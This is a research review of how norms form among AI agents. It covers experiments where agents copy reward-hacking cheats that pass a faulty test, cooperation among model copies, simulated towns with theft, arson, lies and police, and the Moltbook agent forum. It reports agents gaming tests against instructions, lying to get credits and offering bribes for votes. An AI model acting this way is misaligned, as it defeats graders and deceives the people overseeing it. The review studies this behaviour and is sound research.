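Agents can pick up bad standards from one another as well as good ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade getting around the tests. An agent could submit a correct program that failed, report the fault, or cheat by writing a program that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

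Some agents worked in teams and could open a file containing the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic checker marked each program "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. Most of them ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, which produced these results in several of the experiments:

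| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Some agents also began cheating without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that the checker would accept any program that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Of the 68 team agents who saw an empty file and were not told this, 4 cheated.

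Vaid interprets an accepted cheat as a sign of what the group tolerates. It would then affect what Bicchieri calls empirical and normative expectations, since an agent learns both that others break the rule and that they go unpunished. A simpler explanation is that the file shows an agent how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. Both probably contribute. Agents copied the same program more often when the checker had accepted it, but in the experiments with the automatic checker, most agents copied it even when it was marked rejected.

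The note about the audit also said that the cheat's author "was penalized", which is relevant to the prediction that a penalty can deter an agent that has only read about it. The note reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent in that experiment, but it also reported the reversed decision, so the penalty may have contributed little.

Copies of a model often acted alike, as the theory predicted. In one condition, all 84 gpt-5.6-luna agents copied the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times, and each time it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. A team made up of copies of one model may therefore have no cheaters, or it may have cheaters and no agent that objects to them.

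An agent that objects to cheating can greatly reduce its spread. When one agent in a team cheated and nobody commented, 61 of 80 others followed. After one warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. These cheats carried no label. Once the checker had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents copied it despite a warning. A team that mixes models might be more likely to include an objector, but the objector would have to warn the others before the checker accepted the cheat.

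Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. No labels appeared. On one programming problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the first cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

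None of the 3,055 submissions on the networks' other problem involved cheating. One cheat can spread widely through a large group of copies, but whether it does depends heavily on the task.

### What a fresh agent takes over

Two of Vaid's experiments come close to testing a reset. In the first, agents saw an accepted cheat on one problem and then, in the same conversation, moved on to a different problem with an empty file. On the new problem, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had seen no cheat earlier. In the second, fresh agents took over with only the previous agents' notes, and 39 per cent of them cheated, compared with the same 32 per cent.

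So replacing the agent removed most of the effect of the bad example, even though the notes survived. Resets can weaken bad standards as well as good ones. The result doesn't show that notes are generally useless for passing on standards, because an agent may write about its program without mentioning what the checker or its teammates tolerated. It also concerns a habit picked up from others, so it leaves open whether an agent's notes can preserve the effect of a punishment.

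Written advice can sometimes help pass cooperation from one set of agents to the next. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which 12 agents running on the same model repeatedly decided how much to give one another. After each game, the more successful half stayed, and the rest were replaced by new agents that had read the survivors' advice and scores. Over ten such generations, giving increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined with GPT-4o and often collapsed with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

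This is closer to how an operator might replace a team's members than to a reset of everyone at once. But the advice worked together with selection, so giving could have risen as much because of which agents survived as because of what they wrote. Anagnou and Salge also describe a test of Axelrod's metanorms in which agents told to be very bold and vengeful sometimes punished those who had punished cheating.

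### Playing against copies

An agent with no memory of its partner might still cooperate if it knows the partner is a copy of itself. Whether it does depends partly on how the model reasons about their similarity, and experiments have found large differences.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma to play once and a score for how similar the other player's decisions were to their own. Six models always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, which is what causal decision theorists would advise. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of games at a score of 80 per cent, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Kundu and colleagues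 collected only ten decisions from each model at each score, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they were mostly trying to earn points for themselves. Many treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated that cooperating would earn them more points. Lewis rejected this reasoning about replicas.

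An agent that cooperates because it is told that the other player is like it could lose badly to a player that lies about the similarity. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the scores were based on random noise, and three models sometimes cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, misled their agents in this way, but only to study the effect. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 with Qwen3, for 20 rounds. In each round both players received 10 points and could put some into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, so each earned the most by keeping everything, but both earned more if both contributed than if neither did. In some games, the researchers told each player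 that it faced "another AI agent", and in others that it faced its own model.

The effect depended on the agents' other instructions. When both players were instructed to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed an average of 2.3 points less per round if told it was facing itself. When both were instructed to be selfish, it contributed 3 points more. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the players whom they were facing, and stopped asking for their reasons. The decrease shrank to about 0.5 points and the increase to about 0.1.

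Only the last study used real copies, in groups of four. Claude Sonnet 4 agents told to serve the common good contributed up to 2.5 points more when they knew the others were copies. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Across the models and instructions, 7 of 12 comparisons were significant. Believing that the others are copies can clearly affect cooperation, but these results can't be used to predict whether a new model would become more or less generous.

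Knowing that the other players are copies is also of limited use when agents need to do different things. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, telling agents that their counterparts ran on the same model. The agents played each game once, without communicating. The researchers compared their scores with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible joint result in five of seven types of two-player game. Several smaller models did well when they had to make the same choice but came close to the worst possible result when they had to make different ones.

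This is the dropped telephone call problem again. To solve it, copies need some difference between them that a convention can be based on, such as which of them placed the call. Sinishaw and colleagues had no comparison group of agents who didn't know they were playing copies, so the study can't show how much knowing this helped.

Larger groups did worse. The smaller models mostly scored below the equilibrium in games with four to six agents and three actions, and Kundu and colleagues also found cooperation much harder with more than two players. Norms usually have to work in groups of at least this size. Success among copies may not extend to mixed groups either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that most of the 16 models tested cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves.

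### Were these norms formed or recalled?

Language models are trained on human writing, including books and papers about norms, conventions and these games, so an apparently new convention might be an old one reproduced from the training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made this objection to the naming-game study. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the strategy. Many also predicted that everyone would settle on one option.

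Barrie and Törnberg concluded that agents might be reproducing published findings rather than organising themselves. They acknowledged that people can do something similar, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes economic theory predicts. They also argued that the game's code made agreement trivial by narrowing an agent's options after a match.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that a successful pair can hinder wider agreement, because different pairs begin with different letters. When they questioned the models, every answer assumed a game between two players, so the agents were apparently not following a remembered script for a whole population. Such a script would also not explain why a committed minority could overturn a letter the group had settled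 on, or why each model had its own favourite letters.

The reply is persuasive about which letter wins, since that depends on the agents' meetings and on biases that no textbook describes. It is less persuasive about why the agents coordinate at all, because they had instructions to maximise their points and had learned in training how to do so in a game like this.

Anagnou and Salge offer a way to separate these questions. They propose three tests for a norm in any group, whether of people, animals or machines:

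1. Members' behaviour becomes more alike.
2. Members keep it that way by affecting something that matters to one another. If the researcher takes away their means of doing so, the behaviour should stop, unless the members have already made it a habit.
3. Similar groups can end up with different standards.

The naming game produces a norm by these tests, because a mismatch makes the other player lose points and different groups choose different letters. This definition is broader than Bicchieri's, under which the letters are only a convention. Very large groups of copies still fail the third test, because if every group of 10,000 agents chooses the same word, the agents' interactions matter less than the biases they started with.

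Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which a model answered a question after several scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. The model often gave up the correct answer it had given when asked alone, even though the participants were lines of text that could not approve or disapprove of anything. Anagnou and Salge call this conformity an emulated regularity, because people once maintained it among themselves and the model learned it from their writing.

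To find out what agents bring to an experiment, Anagnou and Salge recommend comparing games that have explicit points with realistic tasks that leave the agent to decide what matters. For example, a purchasing agent might be told to get a good deal but receive no score for being kind to the supplier. They also recommend comparing versions of the same model before and after it is trained to be a helpful assistant. Finally, researchers should put agents in groups whose members can reward and punish one another, then remove that power and repeat the experiment many times. They need to measure what agents do, because an agent may apologise after a sanction and carry on as before.

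Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that could not have been in any model's training data. This would help, but a model might still apply a general lesson from familiar games, such as repeating whatever worked last time.

In another test, researchers could let a group develop a standard, then clear every memory and shared record and start again under the same conditions. If the same standard returns every time, it probably comes from the weights, the instructions or the task. If different standards emerge, they depend at least partly on what happened between the members, and only in that case does a member or a record need to preserve the standard.

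## Simulated towns with crime, laws and police

A few teams have built simulated towns where agents spend days together and can steal credits, hit their neighbours and pass laws. These towns are the closest artificial counterparts of Habitat. They are harder to study than experiments in which agents only choose a letter, where researchers can easily clear every memory and start again.

An earlier simulation, Project Sid (2024), placed large populations of agents in Minecraft, where they took up specialised jobs and spread a religion. *Emergence World* (2026), by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at the startup Emergence AI, reports that Project Sid ran for only four hours. The team wanted to watch a town for much longer.

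### Five towns and four models

Their platform, also called Emergence World, has more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. They ran five versions of the town for 15 days each, all with the same ten characters. All ten agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one town, Grok 4.1 Fast in another, Gemini 3 Flash in a third and GPT-5-mini in a fourth. The fifth town mixed the four models. The residents of each single-model town were therefore copies of the same model that differed only in their instructions and in what happened to them.

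Nobody reset these agents. Each had a dated log of events, a diary, a list of its relationships with every other agent, and a name that was fixed from the start. In this respect they were much like Habitat's users.

Agents constantly lost energy and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on whom to reward. Agents could also steal up to ten credits from a neighbour, punch a neighbour, or set fire to a building, which closed it for four hours. The victim of a theft and any bystanders would know who the thief was.

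The instructions called violence criminal and theft illegal, but they also listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore Influence, one of four needs that each agent had to keep up. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues wanted to create moral dilemmas, but a model playing a character could easily take that description as an instruction to act that way.

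Any agent could propose a law, which passed if 70 per cent of the agents supported it. A separate AI administrator then carried it out. Agents could vote to amend the constitution, add a tool, create a new resident or delete an existing one, so they formally had far more power than Habitat's voters.

One article of the starting constitution dealt with copying. It let agents "evolve, fork, rename, or redefine themselves", but held them responsible for what they had done as earlier versions or under earlier names unless the other agents agreed to release them. This is close to Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that related agents might share responsibilities. But Emergence AI wrote the article. No town gained a new agent during the study, so the residents never had to apply it to a copy.

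The police station accepted complaints, but in *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) examined the released logs and found that no report had any effect. The station had about as little power as Habitat's sheriff.

### Crimes, deaths and votes

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Voting | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
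| Gemini | 683 | 10 | Moderate, with some dissent | 12 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | The most votes, and the most divided | 15 |
| Grok | 183 | 0, within about four days | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | None | 0 |

The crime totals come from Emergence AI's own post about its study, *Emergence World*. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to only 237 crimes in the mixed town, so the totals are a rough guide. All the figures describe one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found the same general outcome, though the numbers varied. They used cheap "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions for three of the four models, and all four developers have since released newer models.

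Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reported that Grok committed 180 crimes and "went extinct within 4 days". An agent could die only by running out of energy or by losing a vote on its removal. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the logs that the agents mostly died from lack of energy, some while they still had credits to spend on recharging. All the agents in the GPT-5-mini town also died, although it had almost no crime, and no agents died in the violent Gemini town.

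The Claude agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Their instructions told them not to vote for everything, but only about seven of their 332 votes over the whole run were against a proposal. Emergence AI describes this as a rubber stamp.

The voting rule may have exaggerated the agreement. A proposal passed as soon as six other agents backed its proposer, so opponents who were slow to vote weren't counted. Even so, a group of copies that objects to about one vote in fifty is unlikely to catch many of its own mistakes.

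The Claude agents also obeyed the bans on theft and violence, although nobody would have punished them for breaking the rules. The same order returned each time the researchers restarted the town, which suggests that this apparent norm came from the model and its instructions rather than from anything the residents had worked out together.

The Claude agents were less careful about telling the truth. Akkil and colleagues used an AI classifier to look for lies and checked its findings against the town's records. They confirmed 18 messages in which a Claude agent begged for a credit and claimed to have none when it still had some. No other town had as many confirmed lies, but the Grok town had four in about four days, so both towns had roughly one a day. The paper is inconsistent about whether lying was against the rules. It lists deception among the prohibited acts, but elsewhere lists it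 among acts that broke no explicit rule.

Agents in the Grok town offered to trade favours for votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, though, only two bargains over votes went through, and no bribes did. In one of those bargains, the agent that received the credits returned them publicly.

The Gemini town is the most useful for judging what memory contributes to norms. All ten agents survived, kept their names and memories, met repeatedly and could find out who had robbed them. Sanctions generally work well in small human groups of this kind. Yet crimes were still increasing when the run ended, so memory and lasting membership were not enough to establish norms here, though they may be necessary.

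### A Claude agent turns to theft

Two of the ten agents in the mixed town, Kade and Lovely, ran on Claude. Emergence AI reported that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft there. It suggested that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, which Akkil and colleagues call normative drift.

In the paper's less dramatic account, Lovely committed no crimes and Kade committed three in 4,122 actions, all against Flora, an agent running on Gemini. Flora had been setting fire to buildings since at least the fourth day and had twice burned both Kade's home and the library. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once, listing the fires, and then robbed it twice.

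Kade had no working police to turn to and attacked only the arsonist, Flora, so the attack looks more like a sanction than bad behaviour copied from its neighbours. It also depended on memory, because Kade would have had no grievance without a record of the fires. But Flora was not deterred and set 12 more fires two days later.

Akkil and colleagues also see drift in the opposite direction. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one, perhaps because calmer neighbours restrained them. But the comparison is partly between different characters. Only three of the ten characters in the mixed town ran on Grok, and they did not include Anchor or Flora, who had joined in the violence on the Grok town's first day.

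Crime in the mixed town levelled off towards the end. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the residents may have developed some restraint, but Emergence AI's post gives a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten residents had died by then. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, had committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown.

Mira, an agent apparently from this town, cast the deciding vote to remove itself. By contrast, agents in Rehm's fishery, who wrote their laws as code, generally voted against their own exile. Removal was the strongest sanction available to the residents, but Emergence AI links the vote to a breakdown in governance and relationships and does not describe it as a punishment for crime.

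Survivors later proposed adding a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as carried out and two survivors published a letter of welcome, but Lux never appeared. Like Habitat's voters, the survivors depended on someone else's software to carry out their decisions.

### Police that could prove a crime

Hyland-Wood and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if somebody enforced the rules. They asked Emergence AI for the software behind its town but had no answer by the time they finished their paper. Without it, they built a smaller version, CoordX World, from the instructions, character profiles and logs the company had released. It had the same ten characters and 39 tools. Each run lasted two or three simulated days, and every agent took one turn per simulated hour.

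They carried out four studies, with 79 runs in all, and wrote down the hypotheses and methods for each before its main runs began. Every agent ran on a version of Grok, which they chose as the hardest case. From the second study onwards, they also rewarded crime, with a reward chosen to be large enough to produce at least ten crimes a day in a town with no enforcement.

Under prevention, the software blocked every attempt to punch, threaten, steal or burn. Under deterrence, it let crimes happen, but a victim or witness could report them. If the report was proven, the offender immediately lost Influence, which reduced what it earned from work.

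The researchers compared two kinds of proof: witnesses, and a permanent record with a signed entry for every action. When a report relied on witnesses, the software decided by chance whether it succeeded. The odds matched how often the same crimes lead to legal action in New South Wales, from 6.5 per cent for arson to 48.6 per cent for intimidation. With the permanent record, any true report succeeded.

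Signing the actions made no clear difference by itself. In the first study, a town with a complete record but no enforcement did about as badly as one with neither. The second study added police and produced these totals over five runs of each version:

| Version of the town | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Reports proven by witnesses | 267 | 18 |
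| Reports proven from the record | 260 | 9 |
| Crimes blocked | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, the town's "conflict mediator", committed most of the crimes in every version that allowed them. In the version that blocked crimes, it made 36 of the 37 attempts.

These blocks, like the lock on Habitat's church door, would have worked regardless of what the agents remembered, but the operator has to think of every harmful act in advance. In one run of the first study, the software allowed a limited number of threats, and once the agents used these up, they turned to punching. Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't measure how much such blocks would hinder honest agents.

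The towns with police had more crime than the town without. One reason is that an agent had to walk to the police station to report anything, and few did. Agents made 43 reports for 267 crimes in the version with witnesses, and 11 for 260 in the version with the record.

In the third study, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and reports rose to about one for every three crimes. The record then made a large difference to proof, with police proving 92 per cent of reports when they could use it and 42 per cent when they relied on witnesses. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 with witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of the five pairs of runs, but runs under identical rules varied so much that this could be due to chance.

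Agents usually committed another crime soon after being punished. The median gap was one simulated hour, or a single turn. In the third study, the punished agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came when the run was almost over.

Reporting a crime could also be dangerous, and it gave agents little protection. In the second study, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them, 25 of them in a single run. In the third, they committed 32. Hyland-Wood and colleagues call this retribution, but some of it may have been coincidence, because Anchor attacked its neighbours so often that, even by chance, it would have hit some that had reported it.

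### Did the offender forget?

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the sanctions' lack of effect, although theory predicts that punishment won't deter an agent that doesn't remember it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention that an AI agent may not remember a punishment, but they don't describe what memory their own agents had. The agents could read the sanction, however, and the next crime usually came only one turn later. In its written reasoning, Anchor also treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty, so it had evidently registered at least some of the reports.

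Anchor's instructions explain its behaviour better. Its operator told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and named physical confrontations as one way to do so. Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The police were punishing it for following its instructions, which the sanctions did not change.

The other nine agents ran on the same model and seldom broke the law, so copies with different instructions can behave very differently. This limits the prediction that copies will keep or break a norm together. But the instructions don't explain everything. Anchor committed only three crimes in 15 days when it ran on Gemini in Emergence World's mixed town, and none in the Claude town. Grok seems to have followed the role more literally.

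The penalty was also too small to deter threats. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that a threat gained the offender 80 points of Influence and a proven report took away 210. The expected penalty therefore exceeded the gain only if somebody reported and proved more than 80/210, or about 38 per cent, of threats. In the third study, the police proved a report for about 31 per cent of all crimes with the record and 14 per cent with witnesses, so even an offender that remembered every sanction and calculated perfectly would have continued.

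However, Anchor was probably not weighing rewards against penalties. In part of the second study, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence, which removed most of the reward for threats and punches. Crime fell in three of the six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. If the reward hardly mattered to Anchor, a heavier fine might not have mattered either.

These studies therefore don't show whether sanctions fail to deter agents that forget. To test this directly, researchers could give all ten agents ordinary instructions and set a penalty larger than the gain from crime. They would then erase the memories of half the offenders after each sanction and compare how soon the two groups reoffended.

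The evidence for deterrence is stronger among the agents that were seldom punished. In the second study, agents other than Anchor committed 39 crimes without police, 18 with witnesses and 9 with the record. In the third study, they committed 28 with witnesses and 11 with the record. They received only three sanctions in all, so they can't have been responding mainly to their own punishment. In the version with the record, their instructions included the statement that "a reported crime is always proven", which may have been enough to deter them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the proof from the effect of announcing it.

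They credit the whole reduction in the third study to these other agents, but Anchor's crimes also fell, by a much smaller proportion. Subtracting the other agents' crimes from their totals leaves 126 for Anchor with witnesses and 107 with the record.

*Law in Silico* (2025) found a similar effect in simulated citizens who each decided whether to commit a crime. They offended much more often when the researchers told them that people rarely got into trouble for it, and less often as the described punishment grew more severe. But the model was playing people of a given age, income and education, so it may have been predicting how such a person would react to the threat of prison rather than being deterred itself.

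If announcing a penalty does deter agents, it could still work after a reset, because the new instructions would repeat the announcement.

### When the host cheats

In the first three studies, a single honest program judged every report. Agents that do business together will often belong to different organisations that don't fully trust each other, so for the fourth study Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations. One of them, Org C, included Anchor and in some runs also hosted the town for all three. The rules combined prevention with deterrence, so the host was supposed to block crimes and punish any that got through.

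While the host was honest, there were no crimes. The researchers then programmed it to ignore its own agents' crimes, delete them from the log and file false complaints against the other organisations' agents. Anchor committed 71 crimes over five runs. Agents made 42 complaints, including 15 from Org C's own agents, and the host upheld none. It upheld all 55 of its own false complaints, and each one led to a sanction against an innocent agent.

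Other runs had no central host, and each organisation used the CoordX protocol to check a shared record for itself. An agent's action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it, and a complaint succeeded only if organisations other than the accused agent's found the crime in the record. Org C tried the same three tricks, and none worked. There were no crimes, and all 55 false complaints failed.

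This outcome followed from the rules, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. The rules also allow a different abuse, which the program that cheated for Org C never tried. If both other organisations must accept every action, either can veto a rival's honest work. In a town where agents have to work to pay for recharging, a persistent veto could be fatal.

The researchers had a stake in the result, because two of them designed the CoordX protocol and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They reported every run and published their code and data, which makes selective reporting less likely, but they chose which kinds of cheating their protocol had to withstand.

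The agents' reaction to the dishonest host is more informative, because the rules did not determine it. Agents from the two honest organisations made 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected the victims to stop making complaints that never succeeded. Crimes against them also rose, from 11 to 21, but that accounts for only part of the increase. They did not retaliate more than they had under an honest host, and nobody proposed removing an Org C agent.

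The agents' instructions still stated that a reported crime would be proven from the record. The agents may have kept believing this despite their experience, or two days may have been too short to notice the pattern. If agents trust their instructions over their own experience, a better memory will not be enough for them to notice that an institution has failed.

The experimenters decided what counted as a crime in both towns and built the police. CoordX World therefore compares blocking an offence with punishing it, which was never done in Habitat. But its agents had no part in choosing either remedy, whereas Habitat's users could not agree that killing was a crime.

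## What has been observed among agents in use

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment, vote one another's contributions up or down and gather in communities called submolts. People are only supposed to watch. The builders of the simulated towns gave their agents a game to play or a list of crimes, but no researcher did so on Moltbook. Experimenters therefore did not design any norms that arose there, though the agents' owners may have.

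### How an agent posts and what it remembers

A typical agent on the forum Moltbook runs on OpenClaw, free software that its owner leaves running on a computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner connects the agent to Moltbook by installing a file of instructions from the site. The agent follows them to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a checklist that OpenClaw works through every 30 minutes. At each heartbeat the agent downloads another file from Moltbook's server and follows the steps in it. It looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next heartbeat. The owner also has to confirm the account by email and with a post on X.

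Moltbook can change what agents do by rewriting the checklist for all of them at once. An agent's owner controls the rest, including a file called SOUL.md that describes the agent's personality. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), some agents can edit this file if their owners allow it, and a few have turned hostile after doing so.

Researchers disagree about what the agents remember. Zerhoudi's team writes that the agents have no lasting memory between sessions, whereas Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, list memory as something that sets them apart from the agents in earlier simulations. Both statements are probably too general, because memory depends on how each owner has set up the agent. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, surveyed 53 owners, of whom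 50 had changed their agent's set-up. For 14 of those 50, the latest change was to the agent's stored context, memory or reflection, which suggests that at least some agents have memories and that their owners edit them.

The forum keeps an agent's name, posts and score even if the agent starts each session with no memory of them.

Few agents stayed long. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected data for 40 days, and by the end 92.7 per cent of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times had been silent for more than two days. Most of them would not have been present for a later punishment.

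### Complaints about the token posts

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest claim about norms on Moltbook. It combines ten public datasets from the forum's first month, covering about 148,000 agents, a million posts and three million comments. Software grouped the posts in each of 189 communities by meaning. A language model then read the ten most typical posts in each group and judged whether they followed a clear norm. It found at least one such group in 130 of the communities.

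However, a recurring kind of post may be only a habit. In some of the groups, the posts were near-identical lines of code that agents used to create units of a digital token called mbc-20. A program can repeat a line of code without anyone expecting anything of anyone else.

Those token posts gave Feng's team a better test, because they annoyed other agents. Agents published nearly 600,000 of them that month, more than half of everything posted. On 9 February they published 356,389, or 96 per cent of the day's posts. The token posts appeared in 47 of the 160 communities whose descriptions had nothing to do with cryptocurrency.

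| Communities not about cryptocurrency | Number | Discussed the token posts | Complained about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received token posts | 47 | 30 | 21 |
| Received none | 113 | 60 | 30 |

Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints in communities that had received no token posts as enforcement across community boundaries. But one complaint they quote is "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is a format for structured data). An agent that sees posts from all over the forum can be irritated by its feed without defending any community's standards.

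Agents complained in more than half of the communities that discussed the tokens, but that count includes communities with only one complaint. The team found 305 complaints in all, or about one for every 2,000 token posts.

Moltbook's agents complained, but they hardly ever used the downvote, the one sanction they had. Zerhoudi's team counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

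The team found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. This seems to contradict *MoltNet* only because the team looked for consequences, while *MoltNet* counted words of disapproval. An agent posting tokens lost nothing when another agent complained about it in a different thread.

### Warnings under risky instructions

Moltbook's agents often tell one another what to do, and some of them can run commands on their owners' computers. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) asked whether other agents object to instructions that might be dangerous. They examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. A post counted as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "use", "must" or "how to", and 18.4 per cent did. A comment counted as enforcing a norm if it contained words such as "unsafe", "risky" or "against rules".

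Comments of this kind made up a larger share of replies to instructions than of replies to other posts. Endorsements made up a slightly smaller share, and insults were rare in both groups. Manik and Wang show the size of the difference only in a chart, and they could not tell whether any agent had followed the instructions or heeded a warning.

Their word lists are also crude. "Use" appears in many harmless posts, and a reply may contain "risky" because it agrees with a post about risk. Even if the lists picked out the right comments, the warnings needn't have arisen on Moltbook. Developers train language models to caution people about dangerous commands, so an agent could have had that habit before it joined the forum. The warnings would then be another of Anagnou and Salge's emulated regularities.

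### Why objections change so little

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tested whether agents respond to what others think of them. Its data ran to 8 February and included 290,251 posts. For each agent with enough posts, the researchers took ten in a row and picked out the three with the best votes and the three with the worst. The agents' next ten posts were no closer in meaning to the popular three. The results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random, so votes had no measurable effect on what agents wrote about.

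The researchers also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to the one it had commented on.

Feng's team reports the opposite. Among 9,214 agents, 71 per cent wrote posts that matched their stated personality less well after their most popular post than before it. But the match generally declined during an agent's first week anyway, and the flood of token posts would have lowered it further. Without a comparison like the shuffled votes, there is no reason to attribute the decline to popularity.

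The finding that votes have no effect is therefore the stronger one, but it covers only the topics of posts, and an agent can break or follow a rule without changing topic. The data also end the day before the large wave of token posts, so they can't show whether complaints made any agent stop posting them.

Agents could easily object often but have little effect on each other's behavior. An agent can write an objection in a single session, when a model trained to be helpful and cautious reads something it has learned to disapprove of. The objection works only if the offender reads it, retains it until it next posts, and gives it more weight than its owner's instructions.

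Each of these steps could easily fail on Moltbook. In 91.4 per cent of threads with comments, the author of the post never commented, and until about 1 March the agents' checklist did not include looking for replies. An agent that read a complaint might not remember it after the session ended. If its owner had told it to collect tokens, a complaint gave it no reason to stop, much as the police in CoordX World had no effect on an agent instructed to cause conflict.

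Owners can tell their agents what the agents miss. One man interviewed by Lai's team had given his agent the subject of food affordability. He noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff" and widened its subject to finance. In the survey, 34 of 50 owners said that other agents' reactions influenced their own agent quite a bit or a great deal. This is hard to reconcile with the lack of an observed effect from votes, unless some of the influence goes through the owners, who read the reactions and remember them. The owners may also be mistaken, since the survey relied on their impressions and covered only owners of unusually distinctive agents.

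### What a change of instructions can do

Moltbook's managers could influence agents more directly, through the site's instruction files. Zerhoudi's team used archived copies of these files to find out when they changed, then compared activity before and after the changes.

| Change in early 2026 | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on an agent's first 24 hours | Actions on first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
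| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Such posts per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| About 1 March: don't post just because time has passed | Posts per day on the whole site | 33,868 | 17,616 |
| About 1 March: reply first to activity on your own posts | Threads in which the author takes part | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| About 1 March: upvote what you enjoy | Comments with an upvote | 4.4% | 4.8% |

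The team concludes that hard limits work and that agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. The figures only partly support this. The number of posts halved just after agents were advised not to post needlessly, while the new checklist steps about replying and upvoting made little difference, at least in the four days with data.

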